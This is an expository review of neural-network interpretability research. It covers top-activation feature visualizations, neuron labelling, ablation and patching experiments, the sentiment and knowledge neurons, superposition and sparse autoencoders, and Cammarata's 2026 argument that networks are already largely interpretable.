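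Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people learn what a unit responds to from its strongest examples. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in Inception v1 and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Most participants first saw nine reference images for the unit, which were synthetic images, top photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images.

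Guessing would give 50%. The control group scored 60%, presumably because a square over the main object in a photograph usually matters more than one over the sky. People who saw synthetic images scored about 67%, as did people who saw any other kind, so the synthetic images had no measurable advantage over ordinary top photographs. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and found much the same pattern.

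The small gain matters more here than the tie. The photographs came from the top of each unit's range, where reference images should be most useful, yet nine reference images improved people's answers by only about seven percentage points. Some trials may have been hard for any observer, since difficulty varied with the unit and the image. But people who feel they understand a unit after looking at its top examples may be overestimating how well they could predict its activity.

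Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give a reason to doubt synthetic images in particular. They chose output neurons of Inception v1, whose categories are known, and compared how the earlier layers responded to synthetic images for a category, photographs of that category and photographs of other categories. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations like those from photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the network, activations from synthetic images resembled those from photographs of the same category about as little as activations from photographs of other categories did. The resemblance increased only in the last third.

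Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not apply to the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They also built a network with a small circuit that recognises synthetic images. The network's units respond to photographs much as before, but the builder can make their visualizations show any image, such as the Mona Lisa.

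Their mathematical argument applies more widely, to neural networks in general and even to much simpler functions. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 10. Someone who guesses 5 for every input will never be wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing exactly which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves so differently in between that no method of prediction works well for both.

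The same reasoning covers the top twenty photographs, since they too fix the unit's activation at only a few points. It shows that such examples can't guarantee how the unit responds to other inputs. Trained units may still be much more predictable than the worst case, and the evidence from curve neurons suggests that some are, but finding out requires looking at the rest of the range. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to explore a network and advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis about it.

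### Labelling the whole range

Human raters can also judge labels across the whole range, but this is expensive. If raters judged images chosen at random, most would not contain the concept, and a few careless answers would outnumber the real cases. *Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost by choosing images that are likely to affect the correlation, mainly those that activate the neuron strongly and seem to contain the concept. It then weights each answer to correct for the bias in this selection, which ordinary top-and-random sampling does not do. Having three raters judge each of 180 images, at 0.4 cents per answer, costs about $2.16 per label.

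The study compared five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image networks. In two of the methods, MAIA and DnD, language models write the label, largely from images that activate the neuron strongly. A third, Linear Explanations, fits concepts to the neuron's activations over their whole range. The table gives the average correlation between each method's labels and the neurons' activations, first from the raters' majority votes and then from an analysis that combined the votes with SigLIP's estimates. SigLIP is a model that matches images with text.

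| Method | ResNet-50, votes | ViT-B-16, votes | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and the newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) attribute the newer methods' results partly to their focus on top images, which leads to labels too specific to describe weaker activations. They also found that language models wrote excellent labels for some neurons and poor ones for others.

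Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than the last two columns suggest. The method chose its labels with the help of SigLIP, so using SigLIP in the scoring may favour it. When the study used a statistical method that relied on the raters alone, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant in either network. The finding that no method scored far above 0.2 is more robust. Mistakes by the raters account for some of this, but a typical one-concept label evidently leaves out most of what determines a neuron's activation.

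Labelling has improved since GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, so the error rates from that audit may not apply to newer labels. Some methods show the labeller weak and inactive examples, and another, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides a neuron's range into five bands and labels each separately. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that top examples may be a better guide to the features of sparse autoencoders than to neurons, because each feature is more likely to respond to one thing. That would reduce the problem but not solve it, since the labels Paulo and colleagues produced from top examples had gaps.

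Better labels also make it harder to know what a low score means. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual procedure scores a unit through a one-sentence label, so the score depends on the quality of both the label and the unit. If "music albums" scores badly, the labeller may have missed a better description, or the unit may respond to albums, symptoms and battles and have no good one-sentence description.

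## Does a selective response predict a causal role?

Even a label that fits neuron 212 across its whole range does not settle the use claim, and a large model has too many units for a researcher to test each one carefully by intervention. If networks usually relied on their selective units, a good response claim would be decent evidence for the use claim, which would save her a lot of work. Copy B, with its unused snow detector, would be a rare exception. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers tested this idea, mostly on image classifiers and language models that are small by today's standards. Their results seem at first to contradict one another.

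### Deleting class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in an image network favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average over all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit equally active on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one. If neuron 212 averages 6 on ski slopes and 0.5 on the other classes, its selectivity is 5.5/6.5, or about 0.85.

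Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage was 0.095. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a network with 1,000 classes, deleting highly selective units again did no more harm than deleting others. They warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

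They measured selectivity for classes, not for concepts such as snow, and acknowledged that the result might not carry over. A high selectivity score also doesn't mean that a unit responds to only one class. A unit that is equally active on ten classes out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest scores 0.98, so a "class-selective" unit could easily be a snow detector that several classes depend on.

### Damage that an average hides

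Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar deletions but measured accuracy separately for each class. Their AlexNet sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Deleting that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

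Every class had the same number of test images, so the overall loss is simply the average of the losses for each class:

overall loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss₃₆₅) / 365

A loss of 23 points on one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A loss of one point on every class lowers it by a full point, about 16 times as much. Measured by overall accuracy, unselective units will often look more important than selective ones, even if the network can barely recognise some classes without the selective ones. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

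Averaging explains the 1,000-class result well but the ten-class result less well, because with only ten classes, losing 23 points on one would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 2.3 points.

Looking at the worst-hit class has its own risk, because one of the 365 classes will always lose the most. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by rotating the layer and deleting random directions instead of units. The worst-hit class lost less than when they deleted units. The damaged classes also made sense. When they deleted a unit that responds to waterfalls, the waterfall class lost 50 points, and fountains and hot springs also got worse.

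They also fitted a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's responses, which class would be harmed most by deleting the unit. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet with different random starts and tested it on units from two further copies. The classifier was right 38.1% of the time when given the unit's selectivity for each class, and 38.7% when given how well the unit matched each concept in Network Dissection. A random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. A unit's responses are therefore a useful guide to its role, but the classifier was still wrong for about six units in ten.

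In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network trained on places. They ranked the units by how much deleting each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units deleted | Ski resort or not (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
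|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% in the first column and about 0.3% in the second. Deleting the top four units lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so luck in the ranking does not explain these losses.

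The experiment starts with units that matter to the network's output and checks what they respond to, whereas the researcher wants to infer a unit's role from its response. It shows that the units that matter for ski resorts respond to relevant things such as snow, but the network could still contain a dozen other snow detectors that have no causal role. Units important to many classes also matched concepts more closely than units important to one class or none, which partly addresses this problem.

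The same study tested a network that generates pictures, where the effect of a unit is visible in the output. Switching off 20 "tree" units in a generator of church scenes removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but not to the sky. A use claim requires specific effects like these, although producing them took sets of units rather than single units.

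### Training networks to be less selective

Deletions cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a penalty with α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 with no significant change from the original accuracy. In another network, with ten classes, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made performance worse, and at α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

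The penalty could have shifted selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced their selectivity too.

These results are consistent with the finding about the bed unit, because one network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a selective bed unit while another can depend on one. The claim that neuron 212 represents snow is about one particular network, so deleting units, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a better way to test it than the training experiments. The training experiments do rule out the inference that a unit must be important because networks could not work without units like it. Early training is an exception, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that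 class selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a language model was found at OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple sentiment classifier to the network's final activations and found that one unit had an unusually large influence on it.

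The distribution of that unit's activations on IMDB film reviews had two separate peaks, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this one unit contained almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

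They also intervened by fixing the unit's value. At 1, the model wrote favourable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote complaints, though some of these samples contained praise. They showed only a handful of samples and didn't report how often the change worked or compare the unit with others.

Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the unit two years later. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), they trained classifiers with and without it on four sets of reviews and reported these accuracies:

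| Units available to the classifier | Stanford (%) | Rotten Tomatoes (%) | Amazon (%) | IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy on the Stanford reviews rose slightly. In 1,000 random draws of 100 neurons, most sets did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The original inference was therefore wrong. The small gap in accuracy between using one unit and using all of them shows only that the others add little to a classifier that already has the sentiment neuron. The others still contain nearly all of the sentiment information.

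But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the inputs to a new classifier, which they then trained without it. They left the language model unchanged. Their experiment tests where information about sentiment is available, not whether the model uses the neuron when it writes a review. The samples from Radford and colleagues are still the relevant evidence on whether the model uses it, though they are weak evidence. The sentiment neuron may be the model's main control for the tone of its output even though a classifier does not need it.

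The re-examination also called into question what the final activations represent. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford review reduced the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging the activations over the whole review largely solved the problem. The final state evidently reflects the last few words much more than the review as a whole, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

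### Knowledge neurons

Facts would seem to be harder to find than moods, since a model has so many of them. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons in BERT that hold particular facts, such as that the capital of Ireland is Dublin. BERT fills in blanks, so they gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They then scored each neuron by

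score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's normal activation on the sentence, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its slope. In practice they raised the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the slopes. They kept neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

As a baseline, they picked neurons the same way but scored them by activation alone. Setting the chosen neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for the baseline neurons. Doubling the chosen neurons' activations raised the probability by 31.17%, while doubling those of the baseline neurons lowered it by 1.27%.

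The comparison is lopsided, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that activation is a poor guide to role. The integral works out to P(w) − P(0), which is the drop in probability from setting that one neuron to zero, so Dai and colleagues had in effect chosen neurons for the effect they later measured. The baseline neurons were strongly active but not selective. Their average activation was 2.47 on sentences expressing the fact and 2.24 on random text, so nobody looking for a "capital of Ireland" neuron would have chosen them.

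Other results in the study are more informative. On web sentences that weren't used to select them, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the sentence was likely to express the fact and 0.019 when it mentioned only the subject. So neurons picked for their effect also responded selectively. The effects were also fairly specific. Erasing the 20 neurons most often involved in facts about birthplaces roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on those facts, but raised it by only 1.1% on other kinds of fact.

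When Dai and colleagues changed the neurons' outgoing weights to replace one answer with another, the new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected of a plural neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

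The effects were also too weak to change many answers. In a test where BERT had to choose between forms such as "those horses" and "that horses", the deletion lowered its accuracy from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for knowledge-neuron edits, depending on the model and dataset. The two studies' numbers are compatible, because the right answer can still be much more probable than the alternatives after its probability falls by 29%. They support the claim that these neurons contribute to the answer, but not that they store the fact.

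ROME, which edits the weights of a middle layer instead of a few activations, changes the answer nearly every time. Niu and colleagues found that such edits do not carry over to related prompts as a change of belief would. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for whom to see about a toothache to a lawyer, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. After another edit changed its answer for Canada's capital to Rome, it completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The second test may be too demanding unless the unedited model can complete ordinary facts of this kind in reverse. The first failure is harder to excuse, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing.

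A successful edit may not even show where the fact was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that the model GPT-J could recall. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the correct answer becomes unlikely, then restores the normal activations at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. The fact seems to be stored in the layers where restoration recovers most of that difference.

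If tracing identifies the layers that store a fact, editing those layers should work best. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing explained 1.6% of the variation in success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little for tracing to predict. Because an edit works at almost any layer, its success cannot show that the fact was stored at the layer edited.

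Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship with other editing methods. They studied layers rather than neurons, so the figures don't apply directly to knowledge neurons, but the reasoning does. Writing a new answer into a neuron's outgoing weights shows that the neuron can influence the answer, but it is poor evidence that the neuron stored the old one.

### GPT-4's labels under intervention

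Unlike these studies, Huang and colleagues started with a written label and tested whether the unit did what the label implied. In this other half of their audit of GPT-4's labels, they copied a neuron's activation between prompts, such as those about the following year. They used only tasks that the model solved perfectly, so the model's ignorance could not explain a failure.

Even the neurons whose labels GPT-4 had scored most highly showed little or no causal effect. This is partly unsurprising, since the labels were often wrong about when the neurons were active. But a neuron with a perfect label might also show little effect. If twenty neurons carry the year and the experimenter changes one, the other nineteen still carry the original year. The result is good evidence against treating any of these neurons as the model's signal for the concept in its label, though some of them may contribute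 a small part of that signal.

### Backup pathways

Redundancy of this kind is a general problem for deletion experiments. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a property can be critical to a network and yet seem irrelevant if several neurons share it and only one is deleted. Deleting units in groups is a better test because it can remove a signal and its duplicates together. In their review of the field, they describe a study in which deleting single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while deleting many together suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

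A backup that takes over only when the main unit fails is harder to detect. Suppose that two units both equal 1 on snowy photographs, and that the network's score for "ski slope" is

y = 2a₁ + 2 × max(0, a₂ − a₁)

On a snowy photograph, the second term is zero and the whole score comes from a₁. When the researcher sets a₁ to zero, the second term rises to 2 and the score does not change, so the deletion fails to reveal a₁'s contribution. She can reveal it by holding the second term at its normal value of zero while she deletes a₁, which reduces the score to 0.

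Training can encourage redundancy. Dropout, a common technique, turns off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues reason that a network can become robust to this by copying information into several directions. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, deleting any one unit in that layer reduced accuracy much less on the worst-affected class. Fewer units in the layer matched a concept, and units in the previous layer became more important. A null result from a single deletion is therefore weaker evidence in networks trained with dropout.

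### False positives from patching

Patching can make the opposite mistake when a researcher patches a direction instead of a whole neuron or layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first equals 1 on snowy photographs and 0 on others, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on real photographs, but later layers would respond to it strongly if it ever became active:

y = 0x₁ + 2x₂

Neither neuron carries information about snow to the output. The researcher now patches along the direction halfway between them, which has a weight of 1/√2 on each. A snowy photograph, (1, 0), has a value of 1/√2 along this direction, and a beach, (0, 0), has a value of 0. Copying the snowy value into the beach run gives

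(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0.5, 0.5)

and the output rises from 0 to 1. The direction tracks snow and changing it changes the output, so it passes both of the usual tests. It does so by taking its information from a neuron that has no effect and its effect from a neuron that has no information.

One check is to patch the whole layer. Copying (1, 0) into the beach run leaves the output at 0, and patching part of a layer should not normally transfer more of a concept than patching all of it. Another check is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then test whether the first part varies with snow in real photographs.

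A direction shouldn't be rejected just because it includes a part that later layers ignore. Suppose that both neurons equal 1 on snow and 0 otherwise, and that later layers still read only the second. The halfway direction again includes a neuron that has no effect. But patching it into the beach run now gives (1, 1), which is what a real snowy photograph produces, and the output rises to 2 for the right reason. Most directions in a real network probably include something that later layers ignore, so a rule that rejected all of them would reject good results too. An effect is concerning when it passes through a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen rarely found such effects in GPT-2 and Pythia.

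### Sentiment and emotion in newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested sentiment again, usually with directions instead of single neurons. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) builds a direction for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and removes it from one layer of three language models in the Llama and Qwen families. A classifier's accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews falls in all three, while removing random directions of the same size has no such effect. The paper takes this difference as evidence that the valence direction is "doing the work".

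The design does not quite support this. The experimenters trained the classifier on unaltered activations, then removed the direction from the same layer the classifier reads. If the classifier had learned to rely on that direction, it would fail whether or not the language model's later layers use the direction. Donnelly and Roegiest let their classifier adapt to the removal, and it performed almost as well as before. Neither procedure measures the effect on the text the model writes.

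*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It sets the highest-ranked neurons for an emotion to zero and measures how strongly the model's activations still point in that emotion's direction, summed over all layers. Zeroing two to four neurons per layer lowers this score sharply, and zeroing up to 128 lowers it only slightly more. A few neurons therefore supply much of the internal signal, but the score doesn't measure how emotional the text is.

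*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does measure the output. It steers two models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, along a valence direction and records how far the model's preference between positive and negative sentiment shifts. The pushes are small, at most 5% of the size of the activations, which makes it less likely that they force the model into an unnatural state. These are the shifts on film reviews at the 5% setting:

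| Direction | 0.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Random, median of 50 | 0.042 | 0.140 |
| Random, largest of 50 | 0.219 | 0.473 |
| Valence, raw | 0.101 | 0.342 |
| Valence, denoised | 0.799 | 1.208 |
| Sentiment, learned from labelled examples | 1.185 | 2.326 |

The raw valence direction has more than twice the effect of a typical random one, but at least one of the 50 random directions has a larger effect (second row). The denoised version has a larger effect than all 50, which would happen by chance about once in 51 tries. Two directions with the same label can therefore differ several-fold in their effect on the output.

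In the last row, a direction trained to separate positive from negative reviews had the largest effect, and the emotion directions overlap with it substantially. The study notes that this overlap could explain some of the effects without any mechanism specific to emotion. Steering confirms that the denoised direction influences sentiment, but the labels "valence" and "positive review" both predict that result. Only a task on which they predict different outputs could decide between them.

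## Does one unit carry one concept?

GPT-4's neuron labels missed half of what activated the neurons, knowledge neurons supplied only part of an answer, and a classifier could recover sentiment without the sentiment neuron. These results would make sense if networks spread each concept over many neurons, because any one neuron's label would then be partial at best. Much of the field accepted this view in the early 2020s and moved from studying neurons to studying learned features. In October 2026, one of the researchers who first made the case for this view argued that they had misread the evidence.

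### Concepts as combinations of neurons

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a small example of a distributed code. Neurons 1 and 2 are active together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". The top examples for neuron 1 include both cats and chairs, so neither label fits it. A later unit can still separate them by computing max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1), which equals 1 for cats and 0 for chairs and bread. A hundred neurons have 4,950 such pairs. The code fails when concepts occur together, because a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, including the pair for bread.

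Graded directions hold far more than pairs do. A layer of n neurons has room for at least

e^(nε²/4)

directions whose cosine similarities with one another all lie between −ε and ε. With 4,096 neurons, that is about 28,000 directions if ε is 0.1, and about 10 billion if ε is 0.15. Each concept that is present adds some noise to the readings for the others. If k concepts are present at strength 1 and their directions are random, the typical error is √(k/n), or 0.07 for 20 concepts and 0.49 for 1,000. A network therefore has a lot to gain from superposition, as long as most concepts are absent from most inputs.

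The best-known evidence that training produces such arrangements came from Inception v1. Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also traced a car detector into the next layer, where its signal seemed to spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. They interpreted this as the network storing "car" across neurons that mainly detected other things, so that later layers could recover it.

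Polysemantic neurons alone don't establish superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has room for every concept but doesn't align the concepts with individual neurons. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts. Someone labelling the neurons would get the same result as with superposition, but here a simple rotation would recover the concepts.

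Some evidence for the distributed view doesn't depend on superposition. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They found that the components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. This result is compatible with that of Bau and colleagues, who found that mixing AlexNet's channels at random destroyed most of the matches with concepts. Principal components are far from random, so neurons can be better than most directions without being the best available.

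A concept may not fit along a single direction. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *the world inside neural networks*, which describes days of the week as lying on a loop. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a unit that measures position along one axis might output 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Telling those two days apart would require a second unit.

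### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the directions that superposition hides. The best evidence for them is still the blind comparison by Bricken and colleagues, in which the features they learned were far easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic (2025) made features the basis of its research programme, identifying them first and then describing how they interact. But features also have problems beyond their poor performance against null models.

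When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same layer, a feature from the smaller one often splits into several. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64 text split, with separate features for its letters and its digits. A "snow" feature might become "snow on roofs", "snow under skis" and "falling snow". Researchers choose the number of features, so they can't treat that number as a count of the model's concepts.

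Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the layer represents snow by a direction s and ski slopes by a perpendicular direction k, both of length 1, so that a photograph of a ski slope gives s + k. If the autoencoder has one feature for each direction, both have an activation of 1 on the photograph, and the training penalty on activations is 2. If it instead has a ski slope feature of length 1 that points along s + k, that feature alone reconstructs the photograph's s + k equally well, and the penalty is only √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "snow" feature that is inactive on ski slopes.

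Every top example of that feature would still show snow, so someone who looked only at the pictures would miss the gap. Ablating the feature would also leave the network's answers on ski slopes unchanged, which might lead that person to conclude that the network does not use snow to recognise ski slopes. The Arabic-script feature had gaps that other features filled, but those gaps may have had a different cause.

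By 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and features had proved vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. Researchers had turned away from neurons for much the same reasons.

### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

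In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field should go back. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition in Inception v1. He looked again at the pictures for the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

The neuron's responses to other images are good evidence for this label, because it predicts them and "cats and car fronts" does not. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet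 train.

The reported exclusions are less helpful. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron is not active on a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. Both labels predict no activity for the snail. The dobermann has a long, tapering head, so someone who knew only that the neuron responds to pointed things might well have expected activity. A flat-faced Persian cat would be a better test, since "cat" predicts activity and "V shape" does not. The new label also has to account for the furry legs in the neuron's computer-adjusted images.

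Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This more modest claim explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but it leaves open whether a V shape alone activates the neuron as strongly as a cat does.

Cammarata also rejects the other half of the original evidence. If the network had stored "car" across dog neurons, something in a later layer should combine those neurons to recover it, and he finds that nothing does. The commentary *I Can See Everything* quotes his report of more than a hundred neurons in Inception v1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A car detector would have a reason to connect to neurons like these even without superposition. He adds that he has never seen a second circuit of the kind he and Olah took for superposition.

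Cammarata's retraining experiments are more persuasive than either reinterpretation, because they test the effect of limiting a network's size. Superposition predicts that each neuron in a smaller network will respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata trained improved versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. Improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, also raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost zero to between 99% and 100%.

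This is strong evidence that much of the mixing of concepts within Inception v1's units was avoidable, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of photographs.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic have a common cause, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing begins to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the finished network.

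Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to things with nothing obvious in common, but they differ on how those responses develop during training. Under recursive generalisation, the response to "diy" should appear before the response to "do it yourself", and each new response should have a recognisable connection to an earlier one. Under superposition, the network could have grouped its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so neither the order nor the grouping should make much sense. Cammarata reports seeing the pattern predicted by recursive generalisation in every network he has watched during training.

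A computer can check the order of the responses but not whether two of them are "related", and a patient investigator can find a chain of associations between almost any two ideas. A fairer test would have judges rate pairs of responses from one neuron alongside pairs from different neurons, without knowing which were which.

### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% measure

The essay's most widely repeated figure is that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Poles exist because many newer language models calculate a neuron's activation as the product of two sums:

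a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is close to zero when the gate g is well below zero, and close to g when g is well above zero. The other sum, u, can have either sign, so a can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two signs separately.

News reports compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that he, Bills and their colleagues judged interpretable in 2023. Hindustan Times gives a third figure, about 70% for GPT-2 XL.

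| | 1.7% (2023) | 70% (2026) | 90% (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Sample | The whole model | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| Question | Does a short label predict the activations well? | Is there one main meaning? | Is there one main job? |
| Judge | Automatic scoring | Cammarata, with AI tools | Cammarata and colleagues, with AI tools |

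The middle column is the most useful because it uses the same model as the first. GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% has to come from better tools and a less strict question. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, but the judgement of what counts as one meaning could change the figure by much more.

A neuron can easily pass the new test and fail the old one. In the earlier example with a million tokens, the label covered 68% of the unit's total activation, so a judge might reasonably credit the unit with one main function. Yet the label didn't fit most of the tokens that activated the unit.

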